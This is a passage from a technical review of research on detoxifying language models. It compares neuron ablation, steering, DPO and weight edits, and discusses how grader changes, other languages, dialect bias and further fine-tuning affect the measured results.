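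At the settings in the main comparison, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Two of the researchers also rated 60 outputs per method without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the original Llama, 0.203 with ITI and 0.184 with CausalDetox. The two methods differ by about one output in 60, which is too little to show that either reduces toxicity more.

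### How the results compare with neuron methods

Several of these studies tested Mistral-7B, but their results aren't comparable enough to rank the methods. AURA, which damps neurons that detect toxicity, cut the model's toxicity score by 54%. Flipping 32 attention heads cut the number of toxic responses by 34%, and CausalDetox cut the average toxicity score on the ToxiGen pairs by 24%. The studies used different prompts, and CausalDetox used an instruction-tuned Mistral that was less toxic to begin with.

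The measures also differ. AURA's score is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being toxic, halving that to 5% lowers the score only from 93% to 72%. A 54% fall on this measure can therefore represent a much larger change than a 54% fall in an average score.

Gemma-2-2B allows a closer comparison, because Yang's and Goyal's teams used the same prompts and classifier. Patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score by 0.006, while zeroing an autoencoder feature lowered it about ten times as much. This favours the feature, but Yang's team was imitating DPO rather than trying to remove as much toxicity as possible. A residual-stream feature also combines the outputs of many neurons and heads in earlier layers, so zeroing it can remove more than changing any single neuron.

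## Does removal work differently in base and aligned models?

Researchers have tested most of these methods on base models, although most people use models that developers have tuned further. Ablating the same toxic neurons in one model before and after preference tuning would show whether removal works as well after tuning, but a published experiment of this kind is hard to find, if one exists. The closest comparisons have mixed results. One weight edit reduced toxicity less in a fine-tuned model than in the original model, while a method that changes word choice worked better on a tuned model than on an older untuned one.

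### The comparison that would answer the question

A matched test needs four toxicity scores: the base model's before and after ablation (B and B′) and the aligned model's before and after ablation (A and A′). Removal lowers toxicity by B − B′ in the base model and by A − A′ in the aligned one. The aligned model has to be tuned from the base model, and all four runs have to use the same neurons, prompts, decoding settings and grader. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons in both models would also help, because tuning might have made the aligned model more fragile in general.

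Suppose a model chooses between only two words, an insult and a harmless word. The probability of the insult is then the logistic function of the insult's logit minus the harmless word's logit. In the base model, a toxic neuron adds 1.0 to this difference and the rest of the model adds 0.5. After tuning, the neuron adds only 0.6 and the rest of the model subtracts 1.0.

| | Base model | Aligned model |
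|---|---|---|
| Neuron's contribution | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Contribution of everything else | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Chance of the insult, intact | 82% | 40% |
| Chance of the insult, neuron zeroed | 62% | 27% |
| Fall in percentage points | 20 | 13 |
| Fall as a share of the starting value | 24% | 33% |

Zeroing the neuron removes less from the aligned model because tuning had already weakened the neuron. Toxicity also falls by fewer percentage points in the aligned model, but by a larger proportion because it started lower. A researcher could therefore use the same four numbers, toxicity before and after removal in each model, to claim that removal works better in either the base model or the aligned one.

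The disagreement gets worse when tuning has nearly eliminated the insult. Suppose the neuron still contributes 1.0 after tuning, but everything else now contributes −4. The chance of the insult is 4.7%, and zeroing the neuron lowers it to 1.8%. That is a fall of 3 points, compared with 20 in the base model, although the neuron contributes 1.0 in both. This is a floor effect, because a score already close to zero can't fall much further. The relative fall, however, is 62%.

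The change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), avoids both distortions in this example, since it is 1.0 in both models. It works less well for a benchmark average, which mixes prompts with very different starting points. With greedy decoding, removing 1.0 would not change the text from the base model in the table, because the insult leads by 1.5. A benchmark score based on greedy decoding therefore depends on how many prompts are close to the point where the top word changes, and tuning can move prompts towards that point or away from it.

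Floor effects are likely because tuned models usually start out less toxic. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test of toxic output, base models had an average toxicity of 0.281. Instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models each scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower and hardly differed from each other.

### Three of the four scores for GPT-2

Yang and colleagues came closest to running the matched test in the earliest version of their paper. With all neurons intact, GPT-2 medium's Perspective toxicity score was 0.453 before DPO and 0.208 after it. The table gives the base model's toxicity after the researchers zeroed its most toxic neurons, with perplexity in brackets.

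| Neurons zeroed | Regardless of activation | Only those with a positive activation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.403 (21.99) | 0.384 (21.78) |
| 200 | 0.405 (22.41) | 0.366 (21.83) |
| 1,000 | 0.436 (27.34) | 0.320 (30.04) |
| 2,000 | | 0.319 (29.07) |

The DPO model wasn't ablated, so A′ is missing, but we can guess the size of the effect from the base model. Zeroing 200 positively active neurons there lowered the score by 0.087, or 19%. If the DPO model's score fell by the same percentage, it would drop by about 0.04, to 0.168. That is equivalent to roughly 48 of the 1,199 continuations changing from clearly toxic to harmless, which is enough to measure. The fall could be smaller, since DPO already makes the most toxic neurons fire less and makes small changes throughout the rest of the network.

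Ablation could even make the DPO model more toxic. If tuning moves a toxic neuron's average activation from 0.3 to −0.05, zeroing the neuron lowers toxicity in the base model but raises it in the aligned one. A list of neurons that are positively active in the base model may therefore include the wrong neurons to ablate in the aligned model. But if the researcher makes a new list for the aligned model, the test no longer ablates the same neurons in both models. It is probably best to run the test twice, once with the base model's list for both models and once with a separate list for each.

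Yang and colleagues did the opposite of ablation on the DPO model by multiplying the key vectors of its seven most toxic neurons, which makes those neurons fire more strongly whenever they are active. Doubling the keys raised toxicity from 0.208 to 0.487, above the original base model's score. Multiplying them by five raised it to 0.555. Multiplying them by ten, as Lee and colleagues did to reactivate the neurons, gave 0.458, with a perplexity of 37.33.

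The result for doubling is surprisingly strong. If doubling the input to seven neurons more than undoes DPO, these neurons must strongly affect the tuned model, and zeroing them should have a substantial effect too. That is hard to reconcile with the patching results, in which the top 256 neurons accounted for less than a quarter of DPO's effect. Perplexity after doubling was 21.72, almost exactly the base model's 21.70 and well below the DPO model's 23.34. There is no obvious reason why changing the input to seven neurons should reverse a general rise in perplexity from tuning. The researchers may have measured this row on the base model by mistake, and someone should repeat the measurement before relying on it.

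### Comparisons that are nearly matched

Uppaal and colleagues measured toxicity before and after ProFS projection in Mistral-7B and its fine-tuned version. The projection reduced toxicity by 28% in the base model and 22% in the fine-tuned model. The base model also had the larger fall in percentage points (12.1 compared with 7.4) and in log odds (0.52 compared with 0.36), so a floor effect can't explain the difference. However, ProFS finds a new subspace in each model, so the experiments don't test the removal of the same dimensions, and the fine-tuning didn't use preference data.

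Two results from other methods are less informative about this difference. AURA worked about equally well on Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-instruct, but those two models were equally toxic to begin with. Autoencoder directions from the base Gemma-2-2B still worked in its instruction-tuned version, but that doesn't show whether tuning made them more or less effective.

The strongest result in the other direction comes from *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024). Its method, SASA, uses a model's internal representation of a sentence to favour less toxic words as the model writes. On difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, it lowered the toxic rate from 0.892 to 0.171 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.974 to 0.447 in Llama-2-7B, a base model. The tuned model improved more in both absolute and relative terms.

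The paper's explanation is that an aligned model's internal states may carry more information about toxicity. This is plausible, and it would mean that tuning affects removal in two opposite ways, leaving less toxicity to remove but making the direction that identifies it clearer. However, the two models belong to different generations, so the newer one might have had clearer internal states even before tuning. A base Llama-3.1-8B would have been a much better control. SASA also changes which words the model picks, without ablating anything.

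### Edits to models that are already tuned

Beniwal and Singh applied two removal methods to four small tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat. They also included phi-2, which they describe as instruction-tuned, although Microsoft released it as a base model. They didn't test the base versions of the other four, so their results can show whether removal works after tuning but not whether tuning made removal easier or harder.

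Meow2X scales down the layers that respond most differently to toxic and neutral prompts. It multiplies the whole output of each selected attention or MLP block by a factor below 1. At strength s, this factor is 1 − s for "deactivation" and 1 − s/2 for "dampening". An adaptive version weakens a layer more if a few neurons account for most of its difference in response. All three versions also weaken the parts of the layer's output that are unrelated to toxicity.

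The largest differences were in early MLPs in Qwen and in late attention blocks in Gemma. Phi-2 had large differences in both MLPs and attention blocks in its early layers, and mostly in MLPs in later layers. The abstract's claim that toxicity is disproportionately encoded in early MLP layers therefore doesn't fit every model tested.

Beniwal and Singh report that scaling layers reduced toxicity by 25% on average. They also claim that dampening and adaptive scaling reliably avoid severe damage, but their perplexity table contradicts this for adaptive scaling. Applying it to the MLPs of Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity on ParaDetox sentences from 13.56 to 139.30, slightly worse than full deactivation. Small changes in the table mean very little, because the unedited Gemma's perplexity on ParaDetox ranges from 7.65 to 32.46 across rows that should all describe the same model.

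The other method, TRNE, edits the matrix W that produces a block's output. Let μ be the average activation entering W on toxic text and ν the average on neutral text. For an MLP, the edit is

W′ = W − α W(μ − ν) μᵀ / ‖μ‖²

The change has rank one, so it can move the output only along the direction W(μ − ν). When the input is the average toxic activation μ, the new output is Wμ − αW(μ − ν). At α = 1 this equals Wν, the output for average neutral text. At α = 2 the output overshoots Wν by W(μ − ν), the original difference, and at α = 20 by nineteen times that difference.

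Beniwal and Singh argue that the edit leaves neutral text unchanged because its activations are perpendicular to μ. That seems unlikely, since average activations on toxic and neutral text are usually very similar. If μ and ν have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.95, the edit changes the average neutral activation 95% as much as the average toxic one. It would then be close to subtracting the same vector from the model's activations on all text.

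The next table shows the configurations the paper highlights, all of which edit MLPs. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard and PolyGuard, graded the outputs. Each cell gives the value before and after the edit.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength α | Unsafe, Llama Guard | Unsafe, PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.91 → 30.65 |
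| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.17 → 24.83 |
| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.59 → 19.45 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.19 → 35.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.17 → 9,297 |

TinyLlama's result is convincing. Removal cut its unsafe output by a third, as graded by PolyGuard, while perplexity rose moderately. The results for Gemma and Llama are much weaker. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 responses per run. Gemma's improvement on Llama Guard would then come from two responses, and its 3.4-point improvement on PolyGuard is close to what chance could produce. The unedited Llama scored 37.8% in one run and 39.8% in another, so a two-point difference can appear without any edit. These rows were also selected from a larger set of configurations, which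 tends to exaggerate the best results.

At a strength of 20 across ten layers, the models stopped producing coherent text. Llama's perfect safety score in the last row reflects this incoherence, as Beniwal and Singh acknowledge. Phi-2's perplexity reached 40,060. Gemma's rose from 29.9 to 1,744.6, and its PolyGuard rate went up by 21 points, so a grader can score incoherent text as either very safe or very unsafe.

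Limiting each edit to one tenth of the matrix's norm didn't prevent this. If W stretched all 3,072 directions of Llama's residual stream equally, its norm would be √3072, or about 55, times the stretch in any one direction. The limit would therefore allow an edit along a single direction to be about 5.5 times as strong as W's own stretch in that direction.

Editing MLPs lowered the unsafe rate measured by PolyGuard by 6.4 points in TinyLlama and 5.6 points in Llama, while editing attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points, respectively. Beniwal and Singh suggest that MLPs store toxic associations more directly and that disturbing attention triggers refusals, which PolyGuard marks as unsafe.

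A flaw in the method may be a simpler explanation. As the paper describes it, TRNE converts the toxic difference μ − ν into W's output space only when W's input and output have different sizes. In TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B, the attention matrix's input and output are the same size, so the edit subtracts μ − ν itself. But μ − ν describes the outputs of attention heads, and the same numbers have an unrelated meaning in the residual stream. The attention edit may therefore have been close to subtracting a random vector, in which case it shows very little about where toxicity is located.

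The two graders disagreed by 25 to 40 percentage points on the unedited models, and they sometimes disagreed about whether an attention edit had helped. Beniwal and Singh think PolyGuard penalises refusals and evasive answers. This would be a grading error, because PolyGuard is instructed to identify refusals separately from harmful responses. The study has no human ratings to show how common the error was. It would be a serious problem for a matched test because aligned models refuse far more often than base models. The error would add unsafe ratings mainly to the aligned model, and ablating toxic neurons wouldn't remove them.

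Beniwal and Singh leave comparisons with earlier methods to future work. They also don't report results from editing random layers or directions of the same size, which would show whether finding the toxic layers was necessary.

### How toxic pretraining data changes later removal

Differences between base models may matter as much as the difference between a base model and an aligned one. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it easier to detoxify afterwards. They started from the finding that DPO bypasses toxic mechanisms without removing them, and reasoned that if a model keeps its representation of toxicity anyway, a clear representation might be better.

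They first studied the idea in a tiny transformer whose residual stream had four numbers but had to represent twelve features. They define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

where the v's are directions of length 1. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be smaller than √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. Features that were rare in the training data had higher entanglement, and it fell towards the level of the others, about 0.8, as Li and colleagues added more examples. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text will store it on top of unrelated concepts, and removing it will damage them.

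They then pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds. Classifiers that detect toxicity from single attention heads were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average with 25% 4chan data than with none. This average gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses only the most accurate heads.

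To reduce toxicity, they steered 30 attention heads with inference-time intervention at three strengths. They also tuned the models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The table compares the model trained without 4chan data ("clean") with the one trained with 10% 4chan data. They used Perspective to rate the toxicity of outputs from 0 to 100 on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (RTP) and from ToxiGen, which concerns 13 demographic groups. The loss is the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) on ordinary web text.

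| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

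The model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment in the table. The difference is clearest with weak steering, which raised the loss by 0.03 in both models but lowered the ToxiGen score by 5 points in the clean model and 33 points in the 4chan model. The 4chan model's higher starting score can't explain this result, because its final score is also lower than the clean model's.

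The advantage is less clear at greater steering strengths. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model produce similar losses, 2.88 and 2.85. The clean model scores slightly better on RTP (13.33 versus 14.28), while the 4chan model scores far better on ToxiGen (8.19 versus 19.82). Li and colleagues trained their toxicity classifiers for attention heads on ToxiGen texts, which may have made steering more effective on that benchmark.

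Strong steering also raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model, twice as much as in the clean one. If toxicity were less entangled with other concepts, steering against it should do less damage. But the same nominal strength may mean a larger push in the 4chan model, in which case it is fairer to compare the two models at equal loss than at equal strength.

DPO lowered the clean model's RTP score by only 5%, but the 4chan model's by 72%. The 4chan model had a much smaller advantage after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with a final RTP score of 25.78 compared with 28.00 for the clean model. So how much preference tuning reduces toxicity can depend heavily on the base model's pretraining data, and a matched test on a single pair of models might not generalise to models pretrained on different data.

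With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan data and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the RTP score was 13.02 at 10%, 13.19 at 15% and 15.97 at 20%. The best proportion may well differ for larger models, and Li and colleagues recommend finding it by experiment.

The models with 4chan data were also trained on more text overall, because Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant. Adding the same amount of harmless forum posts instead would show whether toxicity itself made the difference or whether the extra data and more informal style did.

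Li and colleagues could also complete the four-way comparison more easily than most, since they already have base models, DPO versions and a steering method, but they steered only the pretrained models. Applying the same shift to the same heads after DPO would test whether tuning makes toxicity easier to steer away from. Switching those heads off in both versions would test removal rather than steering.

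## Do the effects hold when prompts, languages, graders or weights change?

Most researchers so far have tested English prompts from web pages, graded the output with one of two related classifiers, and not trained the model further. DPO's reduction in toxicity carries over to other languages surprisingly well. A reduction is less certain to survive further training, because tuning on harmless data can undo most of it. The scores are also less stable than they look, because the most widely used grader has changed over time and will shut down at the end of 2026.

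### Other prompts

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models on 2,400 prompts. These included 1,000 random prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 1,000 from its most severely toxic, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. They graded the outputs with a classifier for hate speech against groups.

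Instruction tuning cut Llama-2-7B's toxic rate on the severe prompts from 15.2% to 7.8%. But the rate rose from 2.2% to 2.8% on the random prompts and from 7% to 15% on the 100 prompts about gender. Either increase could be due to chance, but most of this model's improvement evidently came from the severe prompts. The other three models improved on the random prompts too.

The 1,199 challenge prompts are a similarly extreme selection, so a good result on them may not tell us much about ordinary use. Hostile instructions are even harder, and AURA largely failed on two of the twelve that Suau and colleagues tried.

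### Other languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' English pairs and tested them in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian. Some prompts were professional translations from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and others were written to elicit abuse specific to one culture. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic according to Perspective, averaged over the languages. Perplexity here measures how well a separate multilingual model predicts the continuations.

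| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

The two smallest models improved most, probably because Li, Yong and Bach trained all the weights in those models. In the larger models, they trained only small added matrices, with less than 2% as many parameters. Perplexity rose by 13% to 37%, and the larger models' text became more repetitive. On knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages, the larger BLOOM model scored about the same as before.

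These results count against the simplest explanation of DPO's effect, that it mainly lowers the scores of a small group of swearwords. If those swearwords were all English, toxicity in Chinese or Russian should hardly have changed. Either DPO suppresses a direction that obscene words in many languages share, or it changes computation that happens before the model selects a word.

Li, Yong and Bach looked for shared neurons among the 196,608 MLP neurons in mGPT. They ranked the value vectors by similarity to an English toxicity probe, took the top 100, and kept the 36 whose average activation on toxic English prompts was positive. The last step excludes high-ranking neurons that are mostly inactive.

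Several of the 36 value vectors promote related words in many languages. One in layer 14 promotes sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and French, among others. The paper also counts a layer-13 vector as sexual, although most of its top words mean "woman", "girl" or "feminine". A vector in layer 3 promotes "criticism", "accusations" and "politician". Suppressing the neurons that these vectors belong to could make it harder for the model to write about women or politics in several languages.

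To test causation, Li, Yong and Bach subtracted a fixed amount γ from the activation of each of the 36 neurons. Average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Increasing the activation of just four neurons turned harmless continuations of "I want to" into obscene ones in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

The fall of 82% is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the neurons contribute to toxicity in the unmodified model. Subtracting γ changes an MLP's output to

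Σ mᵢvᵢ − γ Σ vᵢ, where the second sum covers only the selected neurons

The second term is the same at every token, so the intervention subtracts a fixed vector rather than ablating the neurons. The result is good evidence that the value vectors affect toxic words in many languages. Applying the same offset to 36 random neurons would show how much of the fall in toxicity depends on which neurons are chosen.

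The keys also appear to be multilingual, because the same 36 neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the languages, and their activations fell in all 17 after DPO. Li, Yong and Bach conclude that suppressing these neurons explains why DPO works across languages. That goes further than the evidence, because Yang and colleagues found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect in other models. A general shift in the residual stream could lower these neurons' activations in every language and also reduce toxicity in other ways.

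Transfer was better for languages that mGPT represents similarly to English. Li, Yong and Bach took 200 toxic prompts in each language and measured how often the model's internal state for a prompt was closest to its state for the English translation. This rate correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation in that fall between languages. Spanish, Italian, Dutch and other languages related to English improved most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the least text in mGPT's training data, improved least.

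The grader may explain part of this pattern. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. If Perspective still scored Hindi abuse too low in 2024, Hindi outputs would start with artificially low toxicity scores that had less room to fall.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* offers some independent support for the main result. It found lower toxicity across languages in preference-tuned versions of Llama 2, though these models were trained on much broader preference data. But other kinds of safety training transfer less well across languages. Li, Yong and Bach cite several studies in which models trained to refuse malicious requests in English did so much less reliably in other languages.

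### A grader that changed, and is about to close

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper says 49%), although the text was identical. Jigsaw retrains Perspective's model from time to time and doesn't announce every update.

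Perspective's scores for the same text can change over time, which can make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, had a published toxicity score of 33.2% for the worst of 25 continuations. A few months later, Perspective gave the same continuations 23.6%. A new method as good as UDDIA would have seemed almost ten points better if its developers had graded their own text then and copied UDDIA's score from the paper.

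When Pozzobon and colleagues regraded the output of 37 models on a public leaderboard, the models' scores changed by different amounts, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Scores from different years may therefore not be comparable, even when both come from Perspective, and a constant correction wouldn't fix this. Comparisons within one study are safe if the researchers grade everything at the same time.

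According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain in service until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these can't be used to grade new text. A researcher who ablates a model in 2027 won't be able to compare the result directly with Lee and colleagues' 0.453 for GPT-2. They would have to generate text from GPT-2 again and grade both models' output with another classifier.

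Detoxify is the obvious replacement for Perspective because anyone can download it and keep using the same version. But it was trained on comments from Jigsaw's competitions, which researchers have also used to find toxic neurons. When Detoxify and Perspective give the same result, they may share the same errors, and the intervention may have been built around those errors too.

Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning in Detoxify's documentation that the grader marks profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A method that removes only swearwords will therefore score well on Detoxify even if the model's output remains just as hostile.

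Newer safety classifiers such as Llama Guard let the user write the definition of harmful text into a prompt, so two studies can use the same classifier to measure different things. Safety classifiers also disagree considerably with each other, as Llama Guard and PolyGuard did on Beniwal and Singh's unedited models.

### Harmless text in minority dialects

Mistakes in the labels can also harm particular groups of users. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four older methods to GPT-2 medium. None of them ablates anything, though one, PPLM, changes the model's internal states.

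Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, on their equivalents in African-American English, and on harmless tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mention minorities. Every method they tested this way also raised perplexity more on the African-American English tweets than on the White-aligned ones.

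Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the White-aligned ones. Stronger detoxification widened this gap, and at the highest strength of a method called GeDi, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on the African-American English tweets. Human judges also found that the detoxified models wrote worse continuations of African-American English prompts and, in particular, tended to change the subject.

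Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the Jigsaw labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many genuinely toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity terms as signs of toxicity.

The same could easily happen to a toxicity probe. Suppose abuse and dialect are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and biased labels tilt the probe to w = (0.96, 0.28), where the second number is its dialect component. A harmless sentence in the dialect has the state (0, 2). Subtracting 2w removes 0.56 from the dialect coordinate, and subtracting 5w removes 1.4 of the original 2. The loss increases with strength, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Perplexity on Wikipedia would hardly reveal this loss, because Wikipedia articles contain very little of the dialect.

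### Further training on harmless data

People often tune a model again after its developer has made it safer. In their second experiment, Hawkins and colleagues tuned six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

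W′ = W + BA

The table gives the share of the 2,400 prompts that led to toxic text. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Tuned again on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | | 3.9% | 6.4% |

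Five of the six models became clearly more toxic. In Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B, one training pass through the Dolly dataset undid roughly 90% of the reduction in toxicity from instruction tuning, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base version.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations for future work to test. The models may lose their safety training, in which case each should return towards the toxicity rate of its base version. Or they may learn a style from the new data, in which case their rates should converge. Their results fit the second explanation better. Before fine-tuning on Dolly, the rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3%, and afterwards from 5.8% to 8.8%. Only four of the models have a base version, which is too few to settle the question, but among them the one with the most toxic base (Llama-2) ended with the lowest rate and the one with the least toxic base (Gemma-2B)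 ended with the highest.

The toxicity of versions tuned by other people was just as hard to predict. An "uncensored" Llama-2 reached 10.0%, but a Gemma-2-2B altered to refuse less often reached 0.8%, barely above the original's 0.6%, so refusals are probably not the main reason Gemma's rate is so low. On the severe prompts, a Llama-3.1 tuned for German was less toxic than the original, and one tuned for Chinese was more toxic.

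Hawkins and colleagues didn't test ablated models, which might behave differently. After a ProFS edit, an MLP's value weights are (I − P)W and write nothing along the toxic subspace. LoRA changes them to

(I − P)W + BA

so the part along the toxic subspace goes from zero to PBA. Nothing in the edit keeps this term at zero. But training on a harmless answer raises the score of each word in the answer and lowers the scores of other words roughly in proportion to their probability. If swearwords already have almost no probability, the training has little reason to write along their directions at all. A projection might therefore survive harmless tuning better than DPO's small, widespread changes do, although the attention heads and the unedited layers could still change.

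A researcher could test this by tuning ProFS and DPO versions of the same base model on Dolly and measuring how much toxicity returns in each. Interventions applied during generation, such as steering, would stay in place after tuning, but the direction they use might no longer be the right one.

### When later layers make up for an ablation

An ablation can also fail within a single run of the model. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated for it. It also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the token that is currently most likely. The evidence comes from factual recall, not toxicity. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continue this research.

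Late MLPs could weaken the effect of an ablation even if no other component takes over the lost function. Suppose a swearword leads the best harmless word by 2 points, a toxic neuron supplies 1 of those points, and a later MLP cuts any lead by 30%. The final lead is 1.4. Zeroing the neuron reduces the lead entering that MLP to 1, and the MLP cuts it to 0.7. Removing the neuron's 1 point therefore lowers the final lead by only 0.7, and the model still writes the swearword.

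To measure compensation, a researcher can zero the neuron twice, first with all later layers held at their original outputs and then with those layers free to respond. The first run gives the direct effect and the second gives the total effect:

compensation = direct effect − total effect = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

Subtracting toxic vectors at the last layer came much closer to DPO's effect than zeroing or patching toxic neurons throughout the network did. If later layers compensate for changes to toxic neurons, that could explain some of the difference, since no later layer can respond to a change at the last one. The patching results would then understate what the toxic neurons do. But zeroing or patching would also have a small effect if the neurons don't matter much, and only the two-run test can separate these explanations.

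### Predicting which features will do damage

Some sparse autoencoder features disturb a model more than others, so predicting which ones would help a researcher choose among several toxic features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* reports tests, unrelated to toxicity, of 300 features in each of four models. The researchers added a small amount of each feature's direction at the last token of Wikipedia text, then measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently the feature changes the output from one text to another. Collateral is the number of other features that change, relative to the size of the effect.

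A simple approximation explains why side effects might be predictable. If a later feature j has sensitivity gⱼ to changes in the stream, then adding α times a direction d changes it by about

α (gⱼ · d)

Intervening on a direction that overlaps with many others should disturb many features, and one can calculate these overlaps without running the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the features that overlapped most with others tended to cause the most side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single predictor of side effects was how strongly a feature directly affects the output words.

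Choosing features by their predicted side effects improved both collateral and stability in GPT-2, but only stability in Pythia-70M, a very small model. In Llama, it lowered collateral from 0.281 to 0.209 but didn't clearly improve stability. It helped least in Gemma-2-2B, where collateral fell from 0.450 to 0.433. That is unfortunate for work on toxicity, because Goyal and colleagues got their best steering results in Gemma.

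The tests also used a much weaker intervention than Goyal and colleagues did. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral damage faded when the intervention strength doubled from 1 to 2. Predictions from such small changes may be useless at the strengths needed to reduce toxicity.

### Detecting a property without controlling it

In the toxicity studies, the components that best detect abuse are not always the ones that produce it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a more extreme case outside toxicity. They asked Gemma-2-2B-it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the invented ones.

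Most attempts to use this information failed. Ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the groups changed nothing. Strengthening an autoencoder feature for unknown names by up to 50 times didn't make the model refuse more, and adding the difference between the two groups' average states made it refuse less. A direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" worked better and cut the made-up answers to about 40%.

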